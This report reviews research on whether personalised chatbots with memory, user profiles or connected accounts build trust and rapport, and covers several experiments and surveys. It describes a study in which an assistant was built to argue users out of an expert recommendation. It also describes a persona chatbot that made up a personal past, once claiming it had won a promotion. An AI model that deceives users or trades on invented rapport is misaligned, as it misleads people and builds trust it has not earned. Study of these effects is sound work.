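# Personalised chatbots: when tailoring builds trust and rapport, and when it makes users uncomfortable

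## What personalisation, trust and rapport mean in a chatbot

A personalised chatbot is a conversational program that changes its replies according to information about the person using it, such as their name, job, food allergies or something they typed last month. In 2026, general assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini can all work this way, as can companion apps, shopping assistants and financial advisers. The companies present tailoring as a way to make answers more useful. It is less clear whether it also makes people trust a chatbot more or feel closer to it. Some researchers find that it does. Others find that people warm to almost any chatbot they use day after day, tailored or not, and others find that people become uneasy when a chatbot has information about them. Part of the disagreement is about words, since "personalisation" covers several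 different practices and "trust" covers several different reactions.

### One request, three replies

OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the company's announcement of a new memory system, shows two ChatGPT replies to a request for help planning a few free days in Singapore after a work trip in July. Without memory, ChatGPT suggests the standard tour of Marina Bay, Chinatown and Little India, followed by the Botanic Gardens or the beaches of Sentosa. The other reply draws on a record of a user who photographs wildlife, needs strong air conditioning to sleep and dislikes cramped restaurants. It proposes a bird park and the Night Safari, keeps the middle of the day cool, and advises against Sentosa. If ChatGPT instead opened the standard tour with "Hi Priya, here is your plan", it would add the user's name without changing the advice.

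Health researchers had terms for these differences long before ChatGPT. *Understanding tailoring in communicating about health* (Hawkins, Kreuter and colleagues, 2008) uses "tailoring" for any way of fitting a message to its individual recipient in the hope of making it more effective. It divides tailoring into personalisation, feedback and content matching.

Personalisation, in the narrow sense, signals to recipients that a message is meant for them, so that they pay attention. It has three forms. Identification uses the person's name or picture, as in the greeting to Priya. Contextualisation frames the same content in terms of the person's life. For example, a photographer might read that Marina Bay is the wide shot and Chinatown the close-up. The third form, raising the expectation of customisation, just announces that the message is tailored. *Clarifying the Concepts of Personalization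 and Tailoring of eHealth Technologies* gives the example "This information is especially designed for you."

Feedback tells people something about themselves ("your last trip wore you out because every day had four stops"). Content matching changes the substance to fit the person, as the Night Safari plan does. In the health setting, for example, only people who reported eating no fruit would get arguments for eating it. In ordinary usage "personalisation" covers all of this, and this report uses the word in that broad sense, interchangeably with "tailoring".

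Real replies mix the strategies. The Singapore answer with memory opens by promising a plan built around the user's "known constraints", which raises expectations. It then advises against food halls on the first night, citing the user's dislike of cramped seating, which combines feedback and content matching. If the user preferred that answer, nobody could tell which strategy was responsible.

Experimenters therefore have to choose which ingredient to test, and their choices differ. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) tested contextualisation and kept the content of the arguments the same for everyone. Their 407 British participants read about an invented city deciding on a budget for flood defences, then talked to an assistant that argued against the experts' recommendation. For half of them, the assistant said it would explain things "based on your background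 in" nursing or football, for example, and added matching analogies.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of 992 people who talked to a chatbot about their relationships on five consecutive days, tried to make the tailoring invisible, whereas the previous study made it obvious. Both describe the result as personalisation. In the DeepMind study, the model was instructed to let personal details shape its suggestions without mentioning them. For example, it should recommend the library as a good, quiet place to study, without adding that the user likes quiet places.

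### How a chatbot comes to know its user

A chatbot's language model normally gets its information about the individual user from text that other software collects and passes to it, not from training. That text comes from four sources.

The simplest information to personalise with is what users state outright. ChatGPT has a box for custom instructions, where people write what the assistant should know and how it should answer. A questionnaire collects this kind of information more thoroughly. Participants in the study by Akbulut and colleagues spent a median of 26 minutes on one, covering personality, work, politics, hobbies and recent life events. A second model then rewrote one group's answers as plain-English profiles. A score of four out of five for focus became "often stays on task", and a high score for what psychologists call need for cognition became "likes mental challenges". The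 rewriting model was instructed not to guess at sensitive attributes.

Chatbots can also draw on earlier conversations to personalise their replies. When OpenAI launched memory in April 2024, ChatGPT wrote short notes during a chat, mostly when a user gave a strong cue such as "remember", but these notes went out of date. In April 2025 the company added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that builds a picture of the user from past chats without being asked. A much stronger version began to reach users on 4 June 2026 (Bonifacic, 2026, *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*). It also updates memories as time passes, so that "going to Singapore in July" becomes "went to Singapore in July 2026". In OpenAI's tests, recall of facts rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8%, and adherence to users' preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3%, so the assistant still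 failed to follow a known preference more than a quarter of the time (Windows Report, *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*).

Claude, by contrast, files what it learns under separate topics during the conversation, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*.

Connected accounts give a chatbot far more information about users than they would type into a chat. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) describes how Gemini can draw on a user's Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube history and past searches. These connections are off until the user turns them on. ChatGPT can also use connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region.

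The remaining source is inference, where the system concludes something that the user never stated. Venkatachary lists ways this can go wrong. For example, Gemini may suggest more concerts after finding a receipt for heavy metal tickets that the user bought as a birthday present for a brother. Users can react worse to inferences about their character than to inferences about their taste in music. Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, quotes Mikhail Parakhin on the early memory feature in Microsoft's Bing. The team first planned to let people see and edit their profiles, but users objected to entries like "Has narcissistic tendencies", so the team hid the profiles.

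### How the text reaches the model

When a user sends a message, the software around the model combines it with other information into one long text, which the model uses to generate a reply. This text must fit within a length limit called the context window. The prompts that Akbulut and colleagues published include a description of the assistant's role, rules for good and bad personalisation, the day's topic, the user's message, and either the questionnaire profile or a summary of earlier sessions. In the memory group, a model updated the summary after each day by merging in the latest conversation. The researchers instructed it to include details, such as "has fond childhood memories of eating fondue" instead of "likes fondue". Without the profile or summary, the model would have no information about the user beyond the current chat.

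A five-day summary fits easily in a model's context window, but years of email do not. Gemini 3's window held a million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and Venkatachary writes that one person's emails and photos often exceed this many times over, so the system has to select what to include. When a user asks for restaurants near their hotel on a coming trip, Gemini searches recent email for the booking, looks up past restaurant reservations for clues to taste, and puts the relevant pieces into the window. Google calls this technique context packing. Claude's search of past chats works similarly and appears as a visible step in the conversation. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT looks for past context only when this is likely to improve the reply.

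This selection makes it hard for users to work out what shaped a given answer. ChatGPT shows a summary of what it remembers and sometimes lists sources under a reply, but OpenAI warns that both can be incomplete. Anthropic says that its list of topics covers everything Claude remembers and that users can edit or delete each one. With either assistant, a memory drawn from a chat can remain after the user deletes the chat.

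The companies also handle sensitive information differently. Claude does not store information about health, religion or politics unless the user opts in, and never stores criminal history or government ID numbers. ChatGPT's memory can include sensitive information that the user has shared. Google says it aims to keep Gemini from making unprompted assumptions about matters like health, though Gemini will discuss them if asked. All three chatbots let users turn off personalisation for a single conversation, although Google says it is still rolling this option out in Gemini.

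### Trust, rapport and reliance

Researchers usually measure people's reactions by asking them to rate short statements on a scale. The table gives a sample statement for each concept where Yazan and colleagues or Akbulut and colleagues provide one.

| Concept | Meaning | Sample measure | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in competence | Believing that the chatbot knows its subject and does its job well | "How competent was the AI chatbot you interacted with?" | Akbulut and colleagues |
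| Benevolence | Believing that it serves the user's interests | No direct item | Neither |
| Integrity | Believing that it is honest and unbiased | "This assistant is honest." | Yazan and colleagues |
| Emotional trust | Feeling secure and comfortable about relying on it | "I feel secure about relying on this assistant for my decision." | Yazan and colleagues |
| Rapport | A sense of ease, mutual understanding and closeness | For closeness only: a choice among seven pictures of "Self" and "Other" | Akbulut and colleagues |
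| Perceived personalisation | Feeling that the chatbot tailors its replies | "The AI assistant seemed to know me well." | Akbulut and colleagues |
| Reliance | Acting on the advice | Whether people change a yes-or-no decision after the chat | Yazan and colleagues |
| Persuasion | A change of attitude | Confidence in the experts, from 0 to 100, before and after the chat | Yazan and colleagues |

The labels in published papers need checking against the questionnaire items. Yazan and colleagues report on "competent trust", using a scale adapted from older research on recommendation software, but its three items cover whether the assistant is unbiased, honest and of integrity. None covers whether it knows about flood defences. Neither study measures benevolence directly, which matters because a user might think a chatbot able and truthful and still wonder whether it is acting in their interests.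 The closest item in either study is a rating from "unkind" to "kind", which is closer to a measure of politeness than of loyalty to the user.

Reliance differs from the other terms because it is something people do. Of the 291 participants who at first approved the experts' flood budget, 166 (57%) rejected it after talking to the assistant, yet average emotional trust across the whole sample was 4.52 on a seven-point scale, only half a point above neutral. Trust and reliance can also move in opposite directions. Participants who rated themselves as more familiar with AI scored the assistant lower on honesty and integrity but were more likely to go along with it.

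People may follow advice because they have nothing better and checking it would take effort, as a visitor to a strange town does with a passer-by's directions. Yazan and colleagues suggest, without having tested either explanation, that the AI-literate group may have overrated their ability to judge the advice, or may have followed it strategically without thinking highly of its source. The experiment also made it easy to comply, since the city was fictional and a bad decision had no consequences for participants. Because the budget question had no correct answer, it is impossible to tell from the figures whether anyone relied on the assistant too much.

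### What an experiment can show, and how to read its numbers

Asking users of personalised chatbots how much they trust them is not enough to show whether tailoring builds trust. Frequent users tend to report more trust, as they did in the flood study, and their assistants have had the most chance to accumulate memories. A survey could therefore find more trust among users with more tailored chatbots even if tailoring had no effect. Trust could also come first, if people who already like a chatbot credit it with understanding them. Users' perceptions are also a poor guide to what the software did. Participants whose assistant made no use of their background still gave it 3.87 out of 7 for using that information, close to the midpoint.

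Random assignment puts heavy users and enthusiasts in the tailored and untailored groups in roughly equal numbers, so a difference in trust beyond what chance would produce must come from the version. Yazan and colleagues describe what can happen without an untailored group. A team led by Hause Lin reviewed political persuasion conversations that were all personalised and identified personalisation as the most effective strategy. When the team ran a further experiment with a group that received no personalised answers, it found no significant difference.

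In the study by Akbulut and colleagues, the comparison between the memory and control groups tests the combined effect of memory and instructions, because only the memory group's model was told to personalise. On the first day, people in the memory group were less inclined to follow the chatbot's advice than people in the control group, although there were no earlier sessions for it to remember. The difference in instructions probably caused this.

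Studies often report the size of a difference as Cohen's d, which is the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals spread around their group's average. In the flood study, participants rated how warm the assistant seemed on a seven-point scale. Among those who had the neutral-toned assistant, the average was 4.24 without contextualisation and 4.73 with it. The two groups' standard deviations, 1.34 and 1.28, pool to about 1.31, so

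d = (4.73 − 4.24) / 1.31 ≈ 0.37.

By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a person picked at random from the contextualised group would give a higher rating than a person picked at random from the other group about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The two groups differed far more in whether they thought the assistant had used their background (a d of about 1.03) than in how warmly they rated it.

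The d values that Akbulut and colleagues report tend to be larger than the textbook formula would give, because they divide by only the variation their statistical model leaves unexplained. In the daily ratings, the model also accounts for lasting differences between participants. They planned their sample to detect effects of 0.30 or more, so where they report no difference, they may have missed a smaller one.

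## The case that tailoring builds trust and rapport

The argument that tailoring builds trust starts from how people judge each other. A patient whose doctor mentions last winter's pneumonia learns that the doctor has read the notes, and will probably take the next piece of advice more seriously. Similarly, a chatbot that accounts for a user's nut allergy when suggesting a restaurant shows that it has used what the user told it. The user gets a suggestion they can act on without mentioning the allergy again, and may feel that the chatbot is on their side. A list that is the same for everyone doesn't provide this evidence, even if it is well written.

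### How tailoring could bring people closer to a chatbot

The comparison with a doctor works only if people respond to software somewhat as they respond to other people. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Trust In and Adoption of Online Recommendation Agents*, Benbasat and Wang (2005) found that consumers treated recommendation agents (programs that help people choose products) as "social actors" and saw benevolence and integrity in them. If people react this way, a reply that uses something they mentioned last week can seem like a sign of attention and goodwill, although the program has neither.

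Tailoring can also make people feel understood. Psychologists use the term "perceived partner responsiveness" for the feeling that another person understands, validates and cares about you. *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports two experiments in which Alessia Telari and colleagues looked for this process in conversations with chatbots. In one, a chatbot asked 158 people either small-talk questions or personal ones. The personal questions led people to disclose more, which made the chatbot seem more responsive, and people who found it responsive felt closer to it. However, the chatbot's tone mattered more than the depth of its questions. Telari's team varied how warmly the chatbot replied, not how much information it had about the user, so a warm but untailored chatbot may produce some of the closeness that supporters expect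 from tailoring.

According to social penetration theory, which the psychologists Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor set out in 1973, people become close by gradually telling each other more about themselves. They talk about more subjects (breadth) and more private ones (depth). Two colleagues might begin with where they grew up, move on to trouble with a manager, and months later talk about a divorce. When one person shares something personal, the other tends to do the same.

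A chatbot with memory could keep this process going, because the user does not have to start again each time. *MEM-STRESS* (Shimgekar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which long-term memory led people to disclose more about their health to a chatbot. A chatbot has no life of its own to disclose in return, so one of the experiments described below used an invented one.

Finally, tailoring can make a chatbot feel familiar. If it has picked up the user's nickname, preferred reply length and running jokes, talking to it feels less like talking to a stranger.

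### Komiak and Benbasat's model

The idea that personalisation leads people to adopt software by way of trust comes from research on online shopping. Komiak and Benbasat (2006), in *The Effects of Personalization and Familiarity on Trust and Adoption*, proposed this chain for recommendation agents:

perceived personalisation → cognitive trust and emotional trust → intention to adopt

Cognitive trust, unlike emotional trust, consists of a shopper's reasoned beliefs about the agent, such as the belief that it is competent. Komiak and Benbasat's experiment with two commercial agents supported the model. Shoppers who found an agent more personalised trusted it more, both cognitively and emotionally, and this trust accounted for their greater willingness to adopt it.

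The model also separates using an agent as a decision aid, which narrows the choice to a few cameras, from delegating the decision, which lets the agent pick the camera. Cognitive trust influenced the use of decision aids both directly and by increasing emotional trust, or how comfortable people felt, but it influenced delegation only through emotional trust. Believing that the agent was competent did not make shoppers more willing to delegate unless they also felt comfortable doing so. If the same holds for chatbots that can book and buy things, tailoring that demonstrates competence but leaves people uncomfortable would not persuade them to delegate.

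Familiarity with the agent also raised the intention to adopt it, through the same two kinds of trust. The study supporting tailoring is therefore also consistent with the rival view that people come to trust what they use often.

The closest recent test of whether personalised generative AI builds trust, and so encourages adoption, concerns health advice rather than shopping. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Qin and colleagues in which personalised AI-generated health advice raised people's cognitive and emotional trust, and that trust raised their intention to adopt the advice.

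The model may not apply unchanged to shopping assistants built on language models. Ebrahimi, Ghasemaghaei and Benbasat explain in *The Impact of Trust and Recommendation Quality* that research on recommendation agents first focused on programs that ask shoppers what they need, and only later on programs that infer it from data. A shopper who has just answered ten questions about cameras knows where the recommendation came from, but one whose chatbot draws on months of old conversations may not, and could find the same recommendation either more impressive or more puzzling.

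### What people who confide in chatbots report

Trust matters when people use a chatbot for emotional support, because they disclose private things and often have no professional to check the advice. *Generative Confidants* (Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine, 2026) studied 24 adults who already used general-purpose chatbots this way at least once a week. Over two weeks, they wrote 92 diary entries and shared 75 chat transcripts, and each then gave an interview.

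All 24 participants valued useful information that fitted their situation, and many said it was crucial to their trust that a chatbot accurately understood what they had shared. The transcripts contain several kinds of tailoring. In 42 of the 75 conversations, the chatbot asked a personal question within its first three messages. It also gave advice based on the person's circumstances and copied their style, calling one participant "mate" and another "brother".

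Users did much of the tailoring themselves. Seventeen of the 24 described learning to shape the chatbot's replies by correcting it, rewriting their prompts or asking it to remember how they liked to be answered. One participant, Miran (a pseudonym), said that "the specificity of my instructions makes me trust the AI a bit more". Miran's trust came from having control over the chatbot, whereas the trust in the doctor example came from being known.

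Volpato and colleagues describe trust developing in stages. Many participants were sceptical at first and used a chatbot for other tasks, then gradually began discussing their feelings with it. They checked its information against what they already knew, learned to steer it, and came to see it as partly like a human and partly like a machine. Eleven described a later stage of habitual use and emotional closeness. The researchers warn that the familiarity customisation brings can feel like trust without being a good basis for it. People can be at ease with a chatbot without having weighed the benefits and risks of depending on it.

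Amat-Lefort and colleagues measured the link between personalisation and trust. In November 2025 they surveyed people in the United States, Britain, Spain, Italy, France, Germany and the Netherlands, and analysed the answers of 1,343 who had used an AI chatbot for emotional support. Participants rated statements on a five-point scale, including "The chatbot remembers relevant details from past interactions" for personalisation and "Overall, I trust the chatbot" for trust.

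The researchers then fitted a structural equation model, a set of linked regressions that estimates how strongly each quality goes with another while holding the rest constant. People who scored one standard deviation higher on personalisation scored about 0.26 standard deviations higher on trust. The corresponding figures were 0.49 for privacy and 0.15 for how human the chatbot seemed. The privacy figure is probably inflated, because one of the statements used to measure privacy, "I trust the chatbot to handle sensitive information safely", also partly measures trust.

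The model also estimates how personalisation relates to how often people use a chatbot for support. There are two routes, one through trust and one through perceived benefits, such as useful advice and constant availability. Multiplying the links along each route gives its strength:

- through trust: 0.261 × 0.348 ≈ 0.09
- through perceived benefits: 0.312 × 0.476 ≈ 0.15

Together they add up to the total of 0.24 that Amat-Lefort and colleagues report. This is the largest total among the four chatbot qualities they examined, just ahead of the one for privacy. More than half of it comes through perceived benefits. Personalisation may therefore keep people coming back mainly by making the chatbot more useful to them, with trust playing a smaller part.

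The link with trust also varied by region. It was strongest in France, Germany and the Netherlands (an estimate of 0.47), weaker in Spain and Italy (0.31), and not statistically distinguishable from zero in Britain and the United States (0.12). The researchers suggest cultural explanations but did not test them.

### Perceived and assigned personalisation

The main objection to this evidence is that it links trust to perceived personalisation, which may be a result of liking the chatbot rather than a cause. If so, tailoring the chatbot more would not increase trust.

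The survey's seven measures included trust, privacy, personalisation, perceived bias and frequency of use, and every pair was strongly related, with estimated correlations between 0.61 and 0.82 in size. A chatbot could easily have one of these qualities without another. It could have an excellent memory, for instance, even if its company doesn't keep conversations private. The most natural explanation for the correlations is that many participants had a good or bad overall impression of their chatbot and answered most of the questions accordingly, which would limit how well the statistical model can separate the measures.

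Selection makes the problem worse, because the analysis includes only the 1,343 people, of the 4,641 who gave valid answers, who had used a chatbot for emotional support. Someone who tried it once, disliked being known and stopped would probably not describe themselves as a frequent user. Volpato and colleagues recruited only regular users, who had presumably found the experience worth repeating.

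The objection applies less to Komiak and Benbasat's study, because it was an experiment, but the chain they tested still begins with shoppers' perception of how personalised the agent was. It applies even less to three recent studies, because the researchers compared versions of a chatbot they had designed themselves.

### The Basel study: names and past conversations

*Conversing with chatbots* (Kern, 2025) describes a study by the psychologists Fanny Lalot and Anna-Marie Bertram of the University of Basel. Participants read sample conversations with an imaginary chatbot called Conversea, then imagined talking to it themselves. The personalised version addressed users by name and referred to earlier conversations, while the impersonal version did not.

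Participants rated the personalised version as more benevolent and more competent. Lalot says they also saw it as more human, which made them more willing to use it and to share personal information with it. But neither their ratings of its integrity nor their overall trust in it was significantly higher.

The rest of the study helps to explain this. Competence and integrity did most to make a chatbot seem trustworthy, while benevolence mattered less as long as the other two were present. Personalisation made the chatbot seem more competent and benevolent, but left its perceived integrity about where it was. That makes sense, since remembering someone's name shows attention but doesn't indicate whether the chatbot will tell them the truth.

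The objection about perceived personalisation doesn't apply to the Basel study, because the researchers wrote the two versions. Its weakness is that participants had to imagine being remembered. Reading that a chatbot recalls a stranger's job interview is a poor substitute for having it ask about your own. In a real conversation, the effect could be stronger or more uncomfortable.

### The persona experiment: a chatbot with a similar past

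In *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport*, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested a more elaborate kind of tailoring in live conversations. They recruited 210 people in the United States to discuss a real worry about work, and randomly assigned each to one of three versions of a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. They analysed 170 participants after excluding those who failed an attention check or went off topic.

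Every conversation began with a few questions about the participant's worry. In the persona group, the system wrote five fictional characters who had faced a similar problem, and the participant picked one to talk to. A computer science student worried about finding work might pick a 26-year-old graduate who had struggled to break into AI research. The chatbot spoke as that character and described how it had coped. In a second group, the chatbot had no character but made brief, generic remarks about its own feelings or preferences. In a third group, it did neither. All three versions could use what the participant had typed, so the experiment tests the effect of adding a matching character, not of tailoring as a whole.

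The table gives average ratings on a seven-point scale.

| Rating | No persona | Generic remarks about itself | Matching persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant to me | 4.19 | 4.24 | 5.75 |
| Bond with the chatbot | 2.89 | 3.25 | 4.26 |
| Personal interest | 3.02 | 3.41 | 4.25 |
| Engagement | 4.57 | 4.92 | 5.56 |
| Intention to continue in future | 4.15 | 4.03 | 4.82 |

The effect on relevance and bonding was fairly large for a single short conversation. For bonding, the reported effect size implies that a random person from the persona group would give a higher rating than one from the group with no persona about 70% of the time, counting ties as half, but the persona group's average was only just above the midpoint of the scale. Generic remarks by the chatbot about itself had little effect on any measure, which suggests that a relevant story helps more than self-disclosure alone. Of the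 seven user experience ratings, only engagement showed a reliable trend across the three groups after correction for multiple tests. Oh and colleagues measured rapport but not trust, so the experiment cannot show whether people also believed the advice more.

The researchers also looked for the mutual disclosure that social penetration theory predicts, using GPT-4o to score how personal each message was. After the persona chatbot shared something personal, the participant's next message was deeply personal 62% of the time, compared with 25% after its other messages. There was no such difference after generic remarks (43% and 45%).

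This supports the theory less clearly than it first appears to, because participants in the persona group were on average slightly less personal than the others. They scored 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 1.11 in the group that heard generic remarks and 0.90 in the group that heard none. The persona seems to have affected when people opened up without making them open up more overall. The chatbot may also have told its stories at moments when the conversation had already turned personal.

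Oh and colleagues also acknowledge that letting participants in the persona group choose their own character is a problem. People like things more when they have picked them, and choosing the most relevant of five characters could raise the relevance rating by itself. The researchers allowed the choice because a few opening questions might not be enough to identify the best match automatically. They could have given some participants one of the five characters at random to separate the effect of the character from the effect of choosing it. The random assignment they did use deals with the objection about people who already like chatbots, but it cannot separate these two effects.

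The method is also somewhat uncomfortable. In one conversation, the chatbot falsely claimed that it had "successfully secured a promotion". Gulati and Oliver (2026), in *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, argue that people's trust in chatbots often comes from such design choices rather than from any demonstration that the chatbot deserves it. Oh and colleagues themselves warn that invented experience could lead to undue trust in areas such as mental health or medicine. If tailoring can produce rapport through a made-up past, greater rapport does not by itself show that users are better served.

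### MEM-STRESS: a chatbot that remembers the body

Both of those studies were brief, but the MEM-STRESS study by Shimgekar and colleagues lasted four weeks and used real personal data. Every two days, sixty adults from a university community talked to a chatbot about a recent source of stress. The chatbot had a summary of past conversations for all of them, and for half it also had data from an Oura Ring, a wearable device that records sleep, heart rate and activity.

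The ring produced about 160 measurements a day, far too many to give the language model directly, so the system compared each day with the wearer's own average, put the changes into plain statements, and had a model write a cautious interpretation. When one participant felt bad about a few unproductive days, the chatbot pointed out that their body was showing signs of stress and poor recovery. The participant replied that the energy had gone into travelling with a partner.

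In the final questionnaire, 12 of the 27 ring users who answered the open questions (44.4%) praised the chatbot's tailored responses, compared with 4 of 28 in the other group (14.3%). One wrote: "It didnt need me to explain too much about how I am feeling." More of the ring users also agreed that the chatbot understood their situation accurately (62.1% against 39.3%), but this difference was not statistically significant. With 30 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only large effects. The two groups rated the quality of the recommendations about equally. Stress scores fell from 23.9 to 20.5 on a 40-point scale among ring users and from 22.4 to 21.6 in the other group, but the difference between the groups was again not significant.

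These results are encouraging but don't isolate the effect of tailoring. Shimgekar and colleagues did not assign people to groups at random. The groups depended partly on which flyer people answered, and one flyer invited them to try a smart ring. People who like gadgets may be more easily impressed by a chatbot that uses one. The chatbot also had some memory of past conversations in both groups, so the study compared two degrees of tailoring. The questionnaire did not measure trust directly, although the researchers suggest that people may come to trust an agent that knows about their everyday life.

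Detailed information also gave the chatbot more ways to be wrong. Almost half the ring users reported problems with the sensor or tracking. One complained that the chatbot described a good night's sleep as bad, although the ring had given it a high score.

The study also found an exception to the idea that tailoring encourages disclosure, as the ring users wrote less than the other group in both their reflections and the chats. Shimgekar and colleagues suggest that the chatbot's memory may have replaced some of the users' reflection. Not needing to explain how they feel may make people feel better understood and also lead them to say less.

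### How defenders can answer the objection

Defenders of tailoring can reply that perceived personalisation is the right thing to measure. If tailoring works by signalling attention and understanding, it can work only on people who notice it. One of the ring users in the MEM-STRESS study did not notice that the chatbot was using the data, and there is no reason to expect that person's trust to rise. Comparing whole groups mixes such people with those who noticed, and so understates the effect of tailoring on those who did.

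This is a fair point about the size of the effect, but it does not show which way the effect runs. People who notice tailoring may be the ones who were already paying closer attention or felt more warmly towards the chatbot. Random assignment can establish that tailoring makes a chatbot seem more personal and, separately, whether tailoring raises trust. It cannot show that seeming more personal causes the trust, because researchers do not assign participants a feeling of being understood. The same problem applies to the causal chain in Komiak and Benbasat's model.

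The benefits in the experiments were selective, which is reasonable evidence that participants did not simply like the tailored chatbot and rate everything about it generously. If they had, all the scores should have risen together. In the Basel experiment, personalisation raised ratings of benevolence and competence but not integrity. In the persona experiment, relevance and bonding rose a good deal, while one of the six rapport ratings and several user experience ratings hardly changed. Oh and colleagues make a similar argument, noting that the gains were largest where theories of similarity predict them. However, this pattern does not rule out an effect of choosing a character, which would also show up mainly in relevance.

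The diaries offer another reply, because they follow the same person over time. Xiam (a pseudonym), a participant in the study by Volpato and colleagues, wrote after one conversation of feeling "a little bit of unseen/disconnection" from the AI's replies. Xiam then rewrote the prompt and, in the next entry, reported feeling more seen. Xiam's general liking for chatbots probably changed little between the two entries, so it does not easily explain the difference. However, Xiam had rewritten the prompt hoping to feel more seen, and this is one person's experience.

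Defenders can also say that most of these experiments were too short. If trust develops in stages over weeks, as the diary study suggests, a single conversation will show only the beginning, and the benefits of memory should grow as the chatbot has more to remember. Two large trials have since tested this prediction by assigning people to chatbots with or without memory over repeated conversations.

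## The case that repeated use matters more than tailoring

People often come to trust things just by using them. A commuter who has caught the same bus every morning for a year relies on it, even though the driver doesn't know their name. Trust in chatbots may form the same way. Someone who has had twenty useful conversations with a chatbot has good reason to expect the next one to be useful, even if the chatbot has no record of the earlier ones.

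To separate the effect of repeated use from that of memory, researchers need a group of people who talk daily to a chatbot that has no memory of their earlier conversations. Both large trials included such a group.

### Five days of relationship advice

Akbulut and colleagues randomly assigned participants to a chatbot with a memory of earlier sessions, a chatbot with a user profile based on a questionnaire, or a control chatbot that started each day with no information about the user. Each conversation lasted 15 to 20 minutes and had a set topic. On the first day, people described what they wanted from a healthy relationship. On the third, they explored their boundaries with someone in their life, and on the last, they planned a difficult conversation.

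Of the 1,107 people who completed the first session, 999 completed all five, and the dropout rate did not differ reliably between the groups. If tailoring had driven away the people who disliked it, those who remained would have made it look better than it was.

Participants noticed the tailoring. At the end of the study, the memory group (d = 0.67) and the profile group (d = 0.79) both rated their chatbots as more personalised than the control group did. A failure to notice the tailoring therefore can't explain the other results.

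Yet the groups felt almost equally close to their chatbots. On the seven-picture scale, estimated average closeness over the five days was 4.22 in the profile group, 4.18 in the memory group and 4.16 in the control group. Given the published margins of error, a profile could have reduced closeness by about 0.2 points or raised it by about 0.3, and the range for memory is similar. In the control group, closeness rose by 0.15 points per session, or 0.6 points between the first day and the fifth. Even at the top of its range, tailoring would have added only about half as much closeness as four more conversations with a chatbot that remembered nothing.

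The table shows how several daily ratings changed. The second column gives the control group's average change per session, and the other two show how much faster or slower the ratings changed in the tailored groups.

| Rating | Control group | Difference with memory | Difference with a profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness | +0.15 | +0.03 | −0.02 |
| Usefulness | +0.14 | +0.04 | +0.02 |
| How intimate or deep the conversation was | +0.11 | +0.04 | −0.01 |
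| Willingness to act on the advice | +0.08 | +0.02 | +0.05 |

The only statistically significant difference in the last two columns is the faster rise in the profile group's willingness to act on advice, and that group started lower. Ratings of the chatbot's competence also rose by 0.14 per session, at a similar rate in every group. Ratings of how appropriately the chatbot behaved stayed flat all week, so people did not simply become more generous with their scores.

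Repeated use brought most people closer to the chatbot, but the change varied a good deal from person to person. If individual trends follow a bell curve, the spread that Akbulut and colleagues report implies that closeness fell over the week for roughly three in ten participants.

### Disclosure, reliance and human advisers

Memory may have had some effect on how much people told the chatbot. The three groups reported similar levels of disclosure, but a language model also counted the feelings, opinions, experiences and personal facts in participants' messages. The count rose in every group, about 60% faster in the memory group than in the control group. Averaged over the week, it was 3.34 in the memory group and 3.04 in the control group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The extra disclosures were mainly opinions and personal experiences. This fits the idea from social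 penetration theory that continuity encourages disclosure, although the extra disclosure did not come with any extra closeness. The analysis of the counts was also exploratory, meaning the researchers had not committed to it in advance.

At the end of the study, the researchers tested reliance by asking participants to list up to twenty uses for a paperclip, with a promised bonus for each valid one. An assistant window offered twenty suggestions, ten of which the researchers considered impossible, such as slicing loaves of bread or extending a wifi signal. The tailored groups copied about as many impossible suggestions as the control group did. The memory group accepted more of the plausible ones, by about half a suggestion per person. This was another exploratory result, and it isn't evidence of over-reliance because those suggestions were good.

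The task was a rough test. The "impossible" suggestions included replacing a compass needle, which a magnetised paperclip can do. Everyone saw the same suggestions, so the task could test whether a week of tailored conversations made people less critical afterwards, but not whether people scrutinise tailored advice less.

Akbulut and colleagues also asked people, before and after the study, how comfortable they would be seeking personal advice from different sources. Afterwards, people in the control group were more comfortable asking the chatbot than asking either a friend or an expert such as a therapist, by a little over 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. Tailoring did not change how comfortable people were with the chatbot. It may have affected their comfort with human advisers, which fell in the control and memory groups but stayed about the same for friends and experts in the profile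 group. The evidence is strongest for experts, where the gap in comfort between them and the chatbot was 0.30 points smaller in the profile group than in the control group.

The researchers suggest that a chatbot drawing on a questionnaire seems clearly machine-like, so people are less likely to use it in place of a human, whereas one that recalls yesterday's conversation behaves more like a friend. They did not test this explanation, and it does not fit well with the closeness ratings, which were, if anything, highest in the profile group.

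After the study, participants as a whole found it more acceptable than before for people to seek advice, emotional care and friendship from AI. But the tailored groups endorsed seeking advice from AI less strongly than the control group did, by 0.22 points when the chatbot had memory and 0.15 when it had a profile. These differences are small, and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons.

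### Regret and creepiness

If being known makes people uneasy, the tailored groups should have found their chatbots creepier or regretted sharing so much. The statistical tests support neither of the claims in the caption to the paper's main chart: that a profile may increase regret about sharing information, and that memory reduces creepiness.

The discrepancy comes from the chart's error bars, which extend one standard error either side of each estimate. Bars of that length cover the true value only about 68% of the time, and the usual 95% standard requires bars about twice as long. The profile group's regret was 0.14 points higher than the control group's, with a standard error of 0.09, and creepiness in the memory group was 0.19 points lower, with a standard error of 0.13. Both estimates are about 1.5 standard errors from zero, so the chart's bars exclude zero but 95% bars would include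 it.

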